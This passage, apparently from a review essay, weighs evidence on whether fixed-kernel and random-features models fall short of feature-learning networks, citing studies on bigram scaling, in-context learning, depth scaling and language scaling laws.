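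To prove that a natural task is hard for every kernel, one would have to specify a much larger family of labellings that people might plausibly want for the same inputs, and show that its members are nearly uncorrelated. No one has done this for a natural dataset. Experiments can only show that the particular kernels tested fall short. The image results are what we would expect if photographs had some of the kind of structure in the theorems, but differences in architecture, tuning and computing power could also explain them.

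### Language

Fixed-kernel baselines are rare for language, partly because they need so much storage. The kernel matrix for five million images took about 100 terabytes. OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, has about 2.1 billion words and word fragments, so with one training example for each, the matrix would take about 18 million terabytes. Approximations avoid storing the whole matrix, but those that Adlam's group tried on images lost a good deal of accuracy.

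In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) study a much simpler problem on real text, predicting each word from the one before it. They represent each word by N fixed random numbers and train only a linear map to the next word. If N is smaller than the vocabulary, part of the error remains no matter how much text they train on. The errors measured on samples of OpenWebText and of Wikipedia articles closely matched the predicted ones.

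This limit applies to narrow random features, not to fixed features in general. Enoch and Dohmatob measure the error relative to a full table of next-word frequencies, and that table is itself a linear predictor on fixed features, one per word. Harder cases for fixed features would have to come from longer contexts, where one feature for every possible sequence is impractical.

A second experiment concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to infer a new task from examples in its input. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) uses a standard artificial version of this problem. Each input contains L pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ plus noise, followed by one more vector x whose y the learner must predict. The vector β has d entries and changes from one input to the next.

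Fixed kernels and random-features models learned to do this even for vectors β that never occurred in training. They could because y₁x₁ + … + y_Lx_L is roughly proportional to β, so its inner product with x gives a good prediction up to scale. This inner product is a degree-three polynomial in the input, whatever β is. With enough data, the kernels also learned higher-degree terms and memorised the training tasks, and their error on new tasks rose again.

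The kernels in this experiment need about L²d²/2 training inputs to learn the useful polynomial, or about 600 for L = 7 and d = 5. When L and d are both 1,000, the number is 5 × 10¹¹. Turnbull and Simon accept that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. Their result shows that a capability people associate with large networks is not in itself evidence that fixed features fail, but we can learn little from it about natural language.

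Evidence from full-scale language models is indirect. *Don't be lazy* (2025) reports that some earlier rules for adjusting training as models become deeper leave layers close to their first-order approximation. It also reports that a rule called CompleteP, which avoids this in every layer, improves computing efficiency by 12% to 34% over the best previous method. All the models compared learn features to some extent, and CompleteP also makes it easier to choose good settings, so the improvement does not measure the gap between a network and a kernel.

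A more direct test would compare how quickly kernels and transformers improve with more data on the same text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict this rate for transformers from two properties of the text. One is how fast the correlation between two tokens (words or word fragments) falls with the distance between them, and the other is how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. The predictions closely matched transformers trained from scratch on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. If a strong fixed kernel improved as quickly on the same text, the case for the fourth premise in language would be much weaker.
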